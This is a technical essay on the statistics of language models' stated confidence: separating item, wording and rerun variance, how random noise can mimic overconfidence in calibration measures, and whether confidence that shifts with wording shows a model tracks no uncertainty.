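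For the open models, they ran the 30 prompts at temperature 0. This removes sampling noise from the comparison of wordings, but it can also enlarge the wording effect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how this happens with benchmark scores. Suppose that at temperature 1, a model's probability of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance of those probabilities is 1/12. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each probability becomes either 0 or 1, and the variance triples to 1/4.

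The same can happen with confidence. If a model outputs "90" in 60% of runs and "70" in the rest under one wording, and the reverse under another, its averages are 82% and 78%. At temperature 0, it outputs 90% under the first wording and 70% under the second, so the wording effect grows from 4 points to 20. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise unless the low temperature is itself the subject of the study. Averaging several runs is a better way to reduce noise.

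### Dividing runs among items, wordings and reruns

When the aim is to estimate an average over many items, the items join the calculation. Messing's general formula includes models and temperatures, and for one model at one temperature it comes down to

variance of the mean = σ²(item)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(item-by-wording)/(NV) + σ²(rerun)/(NVR)

Suppose the four variances are 400, 16, 80 and 17, in that order, and the budget is 600 runs.

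| Items | Wordings | Reruns | Standard deviation of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 12 | 5.1 points |
| 50 | 3 | 4 | 3.7 points |
| 600 | 1 | 1 | 4.1 points |
| 200 | 3 | 1 | 2.7 points |

With a single wording, the standard deviation can't fall below 4 points (the square root of 16), however many items the investigator adds. Messing found a similar floor when language models judged pairs of chatbot replies. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the right value only 78% of the time, because the intervals kept narrowing around a result specific to that judge and prompt.

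Extra reruns are the least useful way to spend a large budget here, since the other three divisors can be increased without them. In Messing's safety benchmark, going from one prompt and one judge to three of each reduced the standard error by 49% at 9 times the cost. A design with five prompts, three judges and eight reruns cost 120 times as much as the original and reduced the error by only another 5%.

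Some reruns are still needed to estimate the rerun variance. Messing recommends a small pilot study that varies everything, then a main study designed around the largest source of error in the pilot. Miller's rule is to stop adding reruns once the rerun variance divided by the number of reruns is much smaller than the variance between items, because more reruns would hardly help. In his example of questions spread evenly from impossible to certain, running each question twice cuts the variance of the average by a third and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

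Reruns are more useful when an investigator compares two models on the same questions. A question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, so subtracting one model's result from the other's cancels much of the variance between questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that in such paired comparisons, random variation in the models' output typically exceeds the variation due to the choice of questions.

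Extra wordings reduce error only if they ask the same question and call for the same kind of response. In Messing's study of MMLU, terms involving prompt wording made up 2.7% of the variance of the average over four prompts. That average excluded a fifth prompt, which did not tell the model to answer with a letter, and many replies to it were cut off before they gave an answer. Including that prompt and scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the share from wording to 70%.

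### Percentage points or log-odds

Summing the terms assumes that a wording effect is about the same size wherever confidence lies on the scale. Suppose one wording lowers confidence from 95% to 90% on an easy item and from 60% to about 42% on a harder one. In percentage points, the drops are 5 and 18, which looks like a strong item-by-wording interaction. In log-odds, both drops are about 0.75, so the apparent interaction comes from the choice of scale.

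Log-odds don't always simplify the analysis. In the worked grid, rerun noise has a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points under every wording. In log-odds, it is 0.50 under wording B, where confidence is highest, and 0.20 under wording C. The statistical model assumes equal noise in every cell, so percentage points suit this grid better.

Log-odds are the natural choice when many reports lie above 90% or below 10%, or when the difference between 98% and 99.8% matters to the user. But a few reports at or near 0% or 100% can dominate the results. An investigator who is unsure can run the analysis on both scales. Messing made a similar comparison for right and wrong answers. When he re-estimated the MMLU results on the log-odds scale, items remained by far the largest source of variance, while wording's share rose from 2.7% to 6.1%.

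Right-or-wrong verdicts need a separate model, because a sum of normally distributed effects can predict an accuracy above 100%. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses generalized linear mixed models, which can add effects in log-odds and convert the total into a probability. These models also estimate the difficulty of each item. Investigators still have to compare confidence with accuracy in probabilities, because accuracy is a frequency and the average of several log-odds does not generally convert to the average probability.

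### From variation to miscalibration

The results so far don't show whether the model's confidence is too high. Suppose 6 of the 12 runs in the worked grid gave the right answer. Accuracy would then be 50%, while mean confidence was 80%, so the model would look overconfident by 30 percentage points.

If the runs were independent, the accuracy figure would have a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/12), or 14.4 points. Combining this with the 5.8 points for mean confidence gives

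√(14.4² + 5.8²) ≈ 16 points

A 95% interval for the gap would run from about 0 to 60 points. The error is probably larger, because runs in the same wording tend to succeed or fail together. If wording B gave four right answers, A two and C none, the gaps would be −10, 30 and 70 points. Their mean is still 30, but the standard error calculated from the three gaps is 23 points.

Running one item thousands of times would remove the uncertainty about how often the model answers it correctly, but it wouldn't show that the model is miscalibrated, because calibration is a property of a whole set of items. Suppose a model always states 80% confidence on ten questions, and in every run it answers the same eight correctly and the same two wrongly. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated across the ten, yet it is 20 points too low on each of the eight and 80 points too high on each of the two. A gap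 between confidence and accuracy on one item shows that the model's stated confidence didn't reflect how it would do on that item, which is a failure of discrimination.

The estimate of persistent miscalibration therefore starts with one gap per item, averaged over that item's wordings and reruns:

gap for item i = mean confidence on i − share of runs of i that were right

The average of these gaps over all items shows whether confidence is too high overall. Overconfidence on some items can cancel underconfidence on others, so an investigator would also want to measure the gap at different levels of confidence. However, sorting items by a noisy confidence report introduces its own distortion.

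*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) gives an extreme example of persistent overconfidence. Averaged over several forms of the prompt, the models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy, and the intervals for this gap excluded zero in all 22 combinations that qualified for the analysis. Rewording the request to ask for a percentage changed the gap by less than 10 points for four of the five models, and all five remained overconfident. A wording effect of that size can't explain a 60-point gap, so more reruns or more wordings of this kind would not have fixed these models' confidence.

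The 22 combinations exclude prompts for which the software could read a confidence in too few replies. For one Mistral model, the readable share fell as low as 29% under some prompts. Missing reports are a problem for any grid because a model may fail to give a number more often on the questions that are hardest for it. The remaining reports would then make its confidence look better or worse than it is.

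### Computing errors by item

How certain an overall gap is depends mainly on the number of items. A study with 50 items and 12 runs of each has 600 reports, but it has sampled only 50 questions. Miller warns that a standard error computed from all the answers together is wrong, because several answers to one question are not independent draws. The simplest correct method is to take the 50 item gaps and calculate

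standard error = SD of the item gaps / √50

The size of the mistake depends on how alike the runs of one item are. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, gives the standard formula from survey sampling for the factor by which ignoring such groups understates the variance:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of runs per item and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same item. With 12 runs and a correlation of 0.7, the design effect is 8.7, so the correct standard error is about 2.9 times the naive one. If the gaps in single runs have a standard deviation of 45 points, the naive standard error for 600 runs is 1.8 points and the correct one is 5.4. Average overconfidence of 8 points would look like a firm finding if judged by the naive standard error, even though it could easily be due to chance.

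Miller measured the effect of grouping related questions in real data, including MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems, each worded in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 versions as separate questions gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points for a model's accuracy. Grouping the translations of each problem raised it to 1.62 points.

An alternative to the formula is to draw random samples of whole items, keeping all runs of each item together, and see how much the result changes. Zhu did this with 180 graded answers to only 13 questions. The reliability coefficients for the model's verdicts and for error-free verdicts were almost identical, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.073 to +0.074.

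Even the correct procedure becomes unreliable with few items. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups, below which standard methods tend to understate the error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual normal-distribution intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. It examines alternatives, including a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly.

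### Potash's correction for noise

Potash applied this kind of separation to seven recent models in October 2026. He measured coherence, meaning whether a model's event probabilities agree with one another. In one task, a model reads reports about whether a textile plant will close. Some come from a newspaper that may be either careful or careless. The model states the probability of closure, and in separate calls it states the probability that the newspaper is careful and the probability of closure in each case. The law of total probability connects the answers:

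P(closure) = P(careful) × P(closure if careful) + P(careless) × P(closure if careless)

With the true values, this is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. A model that gave every component correctly but stated 40% when asked directly would be incoherent by 0.41 in log-odds.

Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, which opened with "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". For each case he averaged the three gaps, squared the average and subtracted a third of the noise variance:

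persistent part² = average of (mean gap)² − σ²(noise)/3

The correction is large because GLM 5.3's noise had a standard deviation of 0.53. Even a perfectly coherent model with that much noise would show a typical gap of 0.53/√3 = 0.31 after averaging three wordings.

| Model | Average gap, one wording | Noise | Persistent part (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
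| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

The persistent part can exceed the average gap because it is a root mean square, which gives more weight to large gaps, and because it is calculated from fewer questions. Averaging over wordings should help GLM more than Gemini, because GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, but this is uncertain because the intervals overlap.

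Potash also checked whether each model's persistent gaps pointed in one direction, and for most models they hardly did. DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most questions but consistently wrong on a few. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not fix these errors, because the right correction differs from question to question.

Potash's noise term combines rerun noise and wording effects. This does not bias the estimate of the persistent part, because averaging three wordings shrinks both sources by the same factor. But nobody can tell from these data whether averaging simple reruns would reduce GLM's instability or whether new wordings are needed. The three wordings are also very similar, so an error caused by something they share, such as the order of the reports, would count as persistent even if a more thorough rewording removed it.

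The estimates use 83 cases from 57 items, since some items provide two. Potash calculated his intervals by resampling cases rather than items, so the intervals are somewhat too narrow if two cases from the same item tend to go wrong together.

A model's probabilities can be perfectly coherent with one another and still all be wrong, so coherence does not establish calibration. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed by an average of 0.08 from the probabilities implied by its component answers, but by 0.34 from the true probabilities. In every model, larger gaps between direct and implied probabilities went with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this correlation is automatic, because when two figures for the same probability disagree, at least one must be wrong.

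### How unreliability limits correlations

Researchers often want to know whether stated confidence goes along with something else, such as accuracy, token probabilities or human ratings. Noise makes such correlations look weaker than they are. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses the standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Reliability is the share of a measure's variance that reflects real differences between items. The observed correlation between confidence and another measure can't exceed the square root of confidence's reliability, even if the true correlation is 1 and the other measure has no noise. A reliability of 0.40 limits the observed correlation to 0.63.

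For confidence averaged over V wordings and R reruns, the variance model gives

reliability = σ²(item) / [σ²(item) + σ²(item-by-wording)/V + σ²(rerun)/(VR)]

The denominator omits the shared wording term because a wording that lowers confidence on every item by the same amount doesn't change the items' order. The term belongs in the denominator if the level of confidence matters, or if different items use different wordings.

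The table shows the reliability and the resulting cap for two sets of items, assuming the 95.8 from the worked grid is all item-by-wording variance.

| Spread of typical confidence across items | Asked once | Asked in 12 wordings |
|---|---|---|
| SD of 20 points | 0.78 (cap 0.88) | 0.98 (cap 0.99) |
| SD of 5 points | 0.18 (cap 0.43) | 0.73 (cap 0.85) |

The two rows have the same noise and differ only in the spread of their items. In Zhu's simulation, a grader that made mistakes on 4.72% of its verdicts had a reliability coefficient that ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the graded answers differed in quality. A reliability coefficient is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the spread of the items.

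When both measures are unreliable, the highest possible correlation between them is lower still. Two formats with reliabilities of 0.18 would correlate at about 0.18 even if both reflected the same underlying confidence.

A common way to estimate reliability is to split the runs of each item at random into two halves and correlate the results. Since each half has only half the data, the Spearman–Brown formula adjusts the correlation r upwards:

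reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

*The Illusion of Robustness* applies this to the change in a model's accuracy on each question when irrelevant text precedes it, using 20 runs with the text and 20 without. The average correlation between halves was 0.73 on MMLU-Pro (a reliability of 0.84) and 0.50 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions (a reliability of 0.67). On MMLU-Pro, a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would be measured as at least 0.22.

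How the investigator splits the runs into halves determines what counts as noise. If both halves contain the same wordings, wording effects appear in both and look like real differences between items. Putting different wordings in each half treats those effects as error. A user who might phrase the question in any number of ways needs the result from this second kind of split.

Dividing an observed correlation by the square-root term gives an estimate of the true correlation, but the estimate is unstable when reliability is low and can exceed 1. The formula also assumes that the noise in the two measures is unrelated. That assumption fails for Potash's correlations between incoherence and error, because both measures use the model's direct answer. A chance slip in that answer increases both, so noise may have strengthened those correlations instead of weakening them.

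## How random noise can look like overconfidence

Calculating the expected calibration error (ECE) starts with sorting answers by stated confidence. This sorting alone can make a noisy model look overconfident, because many of the highest confidence reports are high partly by chance.

Psychologists first met this problem in studies of people, where two lines of research had reached opposite conclusions. Calibration studies grouped judgments by the confidence people reported and typically found overconfidence. For example, fewer than 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence were right. Studies of how people revise their opinions when they see evidence used tasks where the experimenter could calculate the true probability. They grouped judgments by that probability and generally found the reports too cautious. *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within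 Judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000) describes one such task, in which people judged from a skeleton's bone density whether it was a man's. The densities came from two known distributions, so the correct probability for each skeleton could be calculated.

In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies and found both overconfidence and underconfidence in the same data, depending on how they grouped the judgments.

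### The error model

Their explanation is that a person forms an underlying judgment, and random error disturbs it before it becomes a report. In the simplest version,

report = underlying judgment + random error

Ariely and colleagues use a more general form, in which error can enter while a person searches memory or turns an impression into a number, and need not simply add to the judgment. For a language model, the average stated confidence over many reruns can stand in for the underlying judgment, and the error is then the rerun noise in the variance model. This does not require the language model to have a hidden belief.

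Suppose a model states the probability of 800 events. Half have a true probability of 60% and half 80%. The model's underlying judgments are exactly right, but each report is exact only half the time. It is 20 points too high a quarter of the time and 20 points too low a quarter of the time. On average, the reports and outcomes are:

| Report | Events with true probability 60% | Events with true probability 80% | Events that happened | Share that happened |
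|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60% |
| 60% | 200 | 100 | 200 | 67% |
| 80% | 100 | 200 | 220 | 73% |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 80 | 80% |

Every report of 100% is an overestimate for an event with an 80% chance, so only 80% of those events happen. Reports of 80% include both accurate reports and overestimates, and about 73% of those events happen. Low reports are too low for the same reason. The average report and the share of events that happen are both 70%, so the model isn't overconfident overall, but its reports lie further from 70% than the outcomes do, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

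The calibration error is substantial even though the average error in the reports is zero:

ECE = (100 × 0.20 + 300 × 0.067 + 300 × 0.067 + 100 × 0.20) / 800 = 0.10

Exact reports would have a Brier score of 0.20. Noise adds its average squared size, ½ × 0.2² = 0.02, which raises the score to 0.22. This amount of noise is realistic for people. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, estimated an error variance of 0.02 from almost 40,000 human responses.

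If the same events are grouped by true probability instead, the reports look neither too extreme nor too cautious, because they average 60% for the 60% events and 80% for the 80% events. Reports look too cautious when the true probability is near 0% or 100%. With the same errors, an event with a true probability of 90% would get reports of 70%, 90% and 110%, but the model can't go above 100%, so it reports 100% instead of 110% and its average falls to 87.5%. Errors that are symmetric in log-odds have a similar effect. A shift of 1.5 up or down from 90% gives 98% or 67%, which average 82%.

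### How much noise can explain

If a model's underlying judgments are calibrated, noise can't raise its ECE above the average absolute error in its reports. The gap in each group is that group's average error, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. In the worked example, half the errors are 0 and half are 20 points, so the limit is 0.10, and the ECE reaches it.

This limit rules out noise as the main explanation in some cases. The forecasting system built on GPT-5.4 had an average standard deviation of 0.041 between runs. The average size of an error can't exceed its standard deviation, so noise between runs could account for an ECE of at most about 0.04. The badly overconfident Llama model from the grade-school mathematics test is a clearer case, because its stated confidence averaged 98.8%, which left almost no room for variation.

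Noise adds less calibration error when a model's underlying judgments are spread widely and evenly over the scale. The 80% reports then include about as many 70% judgments raised by noise as 90% judgments lowered by it, and these errors roughly cancel. They don't cancel this way when the judgments cluster around one value, so two models with equal rerun noise can have different calibration errors.

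### Testing for a bias beneath the noise

Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997), in *On the Importance of Random Error in the Study of Probability Judgment, Part II*, used the error model to test for systematic bias. They assumed that a person's underlying judgments are perfectly calibrated but disturbed by random error, calculated how much overconfidence that person's amount of error would produce, and compared the prediction with the data. Overconfidence beyond the predicted level is evidence of a systematic bias.

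In the worked example, if noise were the only source of error, 80% of the events reported at 100% would be expected to happen. If only 65% happened, noise would explain 20 points of the 35-point gap, and the other 15 would need another explanation.

One test of the method used part of the data from an experiment that Ariely and colleagues later analysed in full. In the experiment, 64 people judged statements about which of two large American cities had the bigger population. Each pair came up four times, twice in a true statement and twice in a false one, so the investigators could see how much a person's judgments varied. The correlation between a person's repeated judgments averaged 0.66. Most participants were still overconfident after the correction for error.

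Ariely and colleagues also averaged each person's two judgments of the same statement, which should halve the variance of independent noise. The Brier score hardly changed, from 0.252 to 0.250. Someone who always answered 50% would also have scored 0.250. The calibration index, which is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of those statements that were true, did not improve (0.040 before averaging and 0.047 after). If noise had been the main cause of the miscalibration, averaging should have reduced it.

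Other evidence suggests that overconfidence is partly systematic. In *Option fixation* (Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt, 2007), some participants judged each of two possible answers separately, as if it were the only one on offer. They were less confident and less overconfident than participants who followed the usual procedure. The result suggests that people normally concentrate on one answer and neglect the other, which is a bias rather than random error.

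The test's weakness is that it depends on a model of the error. The predicted overconfidence changes with the shape of the noise and the spread of the underlying judgments, neither of which can be observed directly.

### The split-rerun check

Language models make a simpler check possible because fresh reruns are cheap. The investigator groups the items by the report from one run, then compares each group's accuracy with the mean report from the other runs. The total gap splits into two parts:

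report − accuracy = (report − mean of other runs) + (mean of other runs − accuracy)

The first part is due to noise, and the second is persistent. The check works because the error that put an item in the 100% group affected only the first run. The other runs have their own errors, which average out over the group.

The table shows the results of the check for Model A, the model in the worked example, and Model B, which is overconfident. Model B gives the same reports as Model A, but its events happen 10 percentage points less often.

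| First report | Mean of other runs | Share that happened, Model A | Share that happened, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 60% | 67% | 67% | 57% |
| 80% | 73% | 73% | 63% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 70% |

Model A's stated confidence in its other runs matches the outcomes in every group, so its apparent miscalibration was all noise. Model B's is 10 points too high in every group. When Model B first reports 100%, that report exceeds its accuracy by 30 points, of which 20 are noise and 10 are persistent overconfidence.

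The mean has to exclude the run used for grouping. With four runs in total, including it would raise the mean in the 100% group from 80% to 85%, and Model A would look overconfident by 5 points. Two runs per item are enough if there are many items. In a group of 100 events, the second reports would average 80% with a standard error of 1.4 points. The share of events that happened would have a standard error of 4 points, so adding events would help more than adding reruns. The investigator can also use each run in turn for grouping, as long as they treat all the runs of an item as one unit when calculating standard errors.

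Chance alone can make a model look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Suppose four sets of questions are equally difficult, and a model is 75% confident and 75% accurate on all of them in the long run. In a small test, its accuracy might by chance be 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%. If difficulty is judged by these scores, the model will appear 5 points overconfident on the "hard" sets and 5 points underconfident on the "easy" ones, because the same chance error determines both the difficulty label and the gap between confidence and accuracy.

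To avoid this in human data, Juslin and colleagues measured difficulty on one half of the items and overconfidence on the other half. In their 17 original data sets, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. Splitting the items reduced that drop to 4.2 points. Also correcting for errors at the ends of the scale reduced it to 2.0 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

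### When the check misleads

The check assumes that errors in reported confidence are independent across runs and average to zero around the underlying judgment. It also assumes that each error is unrelated to whether that run's answer is right.

Confidence can't exceed 100%, so random errors near that ceiling don't average out to zero. For the event with a true probability of 90%, the other runs would average 87.5%, and the check would show 2.5 points of underconfidence even though the model's underlying judgment was exact. If a model is overconfident near 100%, the same effect hides part of its overconfidence. Many language models state confidence above 90% most of the time, so for them the ceiling is more likely to hide overconfidence than to create a false appearance of it.

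Skewed noise can distort the mean report anywhere on the scale. Suppose a model's underlying judgment is 90%, but in one run out of ten it misreads the request and writes 0%. The mean report is 81%, so the check shows 9 points of underconfidence, even though nine reports out of ten are right. An investigator who looks at the distribution of reports, or compares the median with the mean, would notice the skew.

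When a model states its confidence in its own answer, the answer can also change between runs. Suppose a model gets each question right in half its runs, stating 90% confidence when it is right and 50% when it is wrong. The answers given with 90% confidence are all correct, but the average confidence in other runs of the same questions is 70%. The check would therefore show 30 points of underconfidence, treating a useful difference in confidence as noise. Fixing the answer and rerunning only the confidence report avoids this.

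As with split halves, the other runs should use different wordings if the aim is to find the miscalibration that remains across wordings.

Even a gap that remains after all this may come from the choice of questions. Juslin and colleagues reviewed 130 sets of human data on general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. Average confidence was 73% whether researchers had selected the questions or sampled them at random from a defined domain. Accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random samples, so nearly all the overconfidence was on the selected questions. Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, doubted that random sampling removes overconfidence. They cite an experiment with randomly chosen pairs of American states, in which people were 75% confident about which state had the larger population but 68%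 accurate.

### One report or the average

Psychologists disagreed about whether overconfidence produced by noise is real. According to Harvey (1997), those who called it an artefact seemed to use "overconfidence" to mean something other than what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. Brenner and colleagues argued for the oldest measure, average confidence minus overall accuracy, which doesn't depend on how the judgments are grouped. The worked example shows no overconfidence by this measure. In Brenner and colleagues' experiment, people predicting others' answers to a personality questionnaire were 72.1% confident on average and 59.6% accurate, so they were overconfident by 12.5 percentage points.

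Noise can still affect that measure when the scale has a floor. People in such experiments report confidence from 50% to 100%, so errors near 50% can only raise the reported number. Juslin and colleagues calculated that this would produce about 6 points of overconfidence when accuracy is 50%, falling to 6 points of underconfidence when accuracy is 100%. If the same estimate held for Brenner and colleagues' task, noise would explain about 4 of their 12.5 points. Brenner criticized the error model in *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000), and Olsson, Juslin and Winman replied to critics in *The role of random error in confidence judgment* (2008).

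Treating noise as an artefact makes sense when the question is whether a model's judgments are biased. A developer needs to know that to decide whether to change how the model arrives at its confidence or just make its reports less variable. But a user who sees one report needs to know how often answers given with that confidence are correct, and that report includes the noise. Brenner and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who tells a client that the chance of winning is 99%, but who is right only 75% of the time when he is that confident. Noise alone could produce that gap, and the client would be as misled as if the lawyer were biased.

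Single reports in the worked example are therefore miscalibrated, even though the judgments behind them aren't. The user can average several reruns or replace a single report with the share of such reports that came true in the past. This recalibration changes 100% to 80% and 80% to 73%.

| What the user relies on | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 0.10 | 0.220 |
| Average of two | 0.05 | 0.210 |
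| Average of four | 0.03 | 0.205 |
| Average of very many | 0 | 0.200 |
| One report, recalibrated | 0 | 0.207 |

Recalibration removes all of the calibration error without extra runs per question, but it can't recover the discrimination lost to noise, so the Brier score stays above 0.200. The right correction also depends on the mix of items. If 90% of the events had a true probability of 60%, events reported at 80% would happen only 64% of the time, and the old correction to 73% would be too high. Averages over many runs don't have this problem, because they approach the underlying judgment whatever the mix.

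Averaging lowers Model B's ECE much less. The ECE is 0.125 with single reports and would still be 0.10 after averaging any number of reruns, so the reports need recalibrating either way.

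## Does confidence that shifts with wording show that the model tracks no uncertainty?

If a model states 90% under one wording and 70% under another, an investigator may suspect that neither number reflects any uncertainty at all. Written out as an argument, the suspicion looks like this:

1. The wordings ask about one proposition, and the model has the same evidence each time.
2. A state that tracks uncertainty gives one value for that proposition on that evidence.
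3. The reports differ between wordings by more than rerun noise.
4. So the reports do not express a state that tracks uncertainty.

Stated confidence tracks uncertainty if it depends on how likely the model is to be right or, when the model is giving the probability of an event, on how likely the event is.

The argument that the model tracks no uncertainty is strongest when the question asks for an event's probability and the rewording is a plain paraphrase. A difference in difficulty can't explain a shift in those cases, yet the largest gap between equivalent wordings averaged 13 points in GPT-4's forecasts. Training could produce such shifts without the model tracking any uncertainty. A model learns to continue text, so if "how likely is it that" and "what is the probability that" tend to precede different numbers in its training data, its numbers may shift with the phrase, regardless of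 the event.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give a similar reason for not treating models' reports as evidence that the models have degrees of confidence. Training makes models good at mimicking human language, through mechanisms unlike those that produce human speech, so a model might write "75%" for reasons unrelated to any confidence of its own. Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues (2025) later critically examined debunking arguments against AI mentality in *Deflating Deflationism*. Even if models learned to write such numbers by mimicry, the numbers might still depend on how likely the model is to be right.

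### Whether the wordings ask about one proposition

Someone who doesn't know that acetylsalicylic acid is aspirin can reasonably be 90% sure that aspirin thins the blood and only 40% sure that acetylsalicylic acid does. The philosopher Chalmers allows for this in *Referentialism and the objects of credence*, where he denies that the objects and properties a credence is about are enough to determine what the credence is in. If he is right, two wordings can describe the same drug and effect and still give a person two different things to be confident about.

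This excuse applies only when the model has failed to connect two names, which an investigator can check by asking it whether they refer to the same thing. If the model answers yes but still gives 90% under one name and 40% under the other, the excuse doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply to "at least 4.0%" and "4.0% or higher", because the difference between them doesn't involve names.

A shift in confidence is easier to justify when the model is rating its own answer, because equivalent wordings can differ in difficulty and the model's chance of being right may differ with them. The argument that the model tracks no uncertainty then applies only to the part of the shift that differences in accuracy don't explain.

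### Whether tracking requires a single value

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994 to explain why people give one event different probabilities under different descriptions. On their theory, people assess how strongly the evidence supports a description A, compare that with the support for an alternative B, and judge

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

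where s is the strength of support. Because support attaches to descriptions, two descriptions of the same event can have different amounts of it. A description that lists ways for an event to happen tends to get more support than a short one, since the list brings to mind possibilities that people would otherwise overlook.

Suppose a forecaster gives "prices will rise by at least 4%" a support of 2, and "prices will rise by at least 4% because of energy, housing or anything else" a support of 3. The alternative, a smaller rise or none, has a support of 3. New evidence then doubles the support for both descriptions of the rise.

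| Description | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 2/5 = 40% | 4/7 = 57% |
| With a list of causes | 3/6 = 50% | 6/9 = 67% |

The forecaster always gives the two descriptions different probabilities, which breaks the rules of probability because both describe the same event. Yet both probabilities rise when the evidence gets stronger. The forecaster's judgments therefore track the uncertainty even though they depend on the wording, so a judge can track uncertainty without giving each event a single probability.

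A defender of the argument can restrict the premise to coherent states, which obey the rules of probability. The premise is then true, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that the reports don't express a coherent state, which is still a real criticism of a model. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Freedman and Toni as evidence that models can't report credences that satisfy the basic axioms of probability. But human judgments break those axioms too, and people still know more about some things than others.

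Support theory covers descriptions of the same event that bring different possibilities to mind, so it explains the effect of adding a list of causes much better than the effect of replacing "what is the probability that" with "how likely is it that". It is also a theory about people, and a model could show the same pattern for other reasons.

### From shifting reports to no state at all

Even if a model has a state with exactly one value for each proposition, confidence reports that vary with wording show only that the reports can't all equal that value. They would show that the reports don't express the state only if every report either copied the state exactly or had nothing to do with it.

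A simple model of reporting shows what that assumption leaves out:

report = α + β × state + noise

Here α is a shift that depends on the wording, and β measures how strongly the report depends on the state. Suppose β is 1, and the model's underlying probabilities for two items are 85% and 45%. A wording that raises reports by 10 points gives 95% and 55%, and one that lowers them by 10 gives 75% and 35%. Each item's report differs by 20 points between the wordings, but both wordings rank the items correctly and keep them 40 points apart.

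If the reports don't track uncertainty, β is 0. Rewording the question changes α, or adds noise if its effect varies from item to item, and the size of that effect doesn't determine β.

Studies of how models express probabilities have found distortions that could enter at this stage. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that models put probability expressions in much the same order as people do but assign them higher probabilities. If a model takes "unlikely" to mean 30% and its readers take it to mean 20%, a model with an underlying probability of 30% would convey 20% when asked for words and 30% when asked for a number. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that answers cluster towards the ends of the scale when a model has to give a single probability. Random error could also enter, as it does in the Bayesian Sampler that Zhu and Griffiths applied to language models.

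Rewording a prompt can change which phrase a model is most likely to use without changing the total probability of phrases that share a meaning. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a medical example. Under one prompt, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. Under an equivalent prompt, it gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The two phrases mean the same thing for the patient, and their total is 0.60 both times.

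Anyone could use this reply to explain away any shift. Instability doesn't show that the model tracks no uncertainty, because the report may be distorted. But that possibility is not evidence that β is above zero, which requires a separate test.

### Keeling and Street on sampled reports

Keeling and Street ask whether language models have credences, which they define as mental states that correspond to degrees of confidence in propositions. They consider it plausible that models do, though the evidence is inconclusive. They ask separately whether current methods could measure credences. Both questions would remain even if wording had no effect on a model's stated confidence.

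They argue that a sampled report can't reveal a credence directly. For that, the model would have to report a credence of c exactly when it has one. But the software draws each report at random from several that the model might have produced, so even if the model has a credence of 75%, chance determines whether it writes "75%".

One reply is that evidence doesn't have to meet this standard. If a model's reports vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, about two-thirds of them fall within 4 points of their average, so a single report is a fairly good estimate of that average. Keeling and Street accept that a person with a given credence is also disposed to report numbers near it, and that no single number is a reliable guide to that credence.

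Keeling and Street also consider inferring a model's credence indirectly, from its answers over many runs. If a model is asked 100 times how confident it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and nearly all its replies fall between 93% and 97%, it is plausible to infer a credence of about 95%. But the spread of replies depends on settings that the user controls. A low temperature, or a rule that discards all but the most likely tokens, can make almost any model look consistent. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1 and discarding no tokens, since these settings preserve the probabilities the model learned in training.

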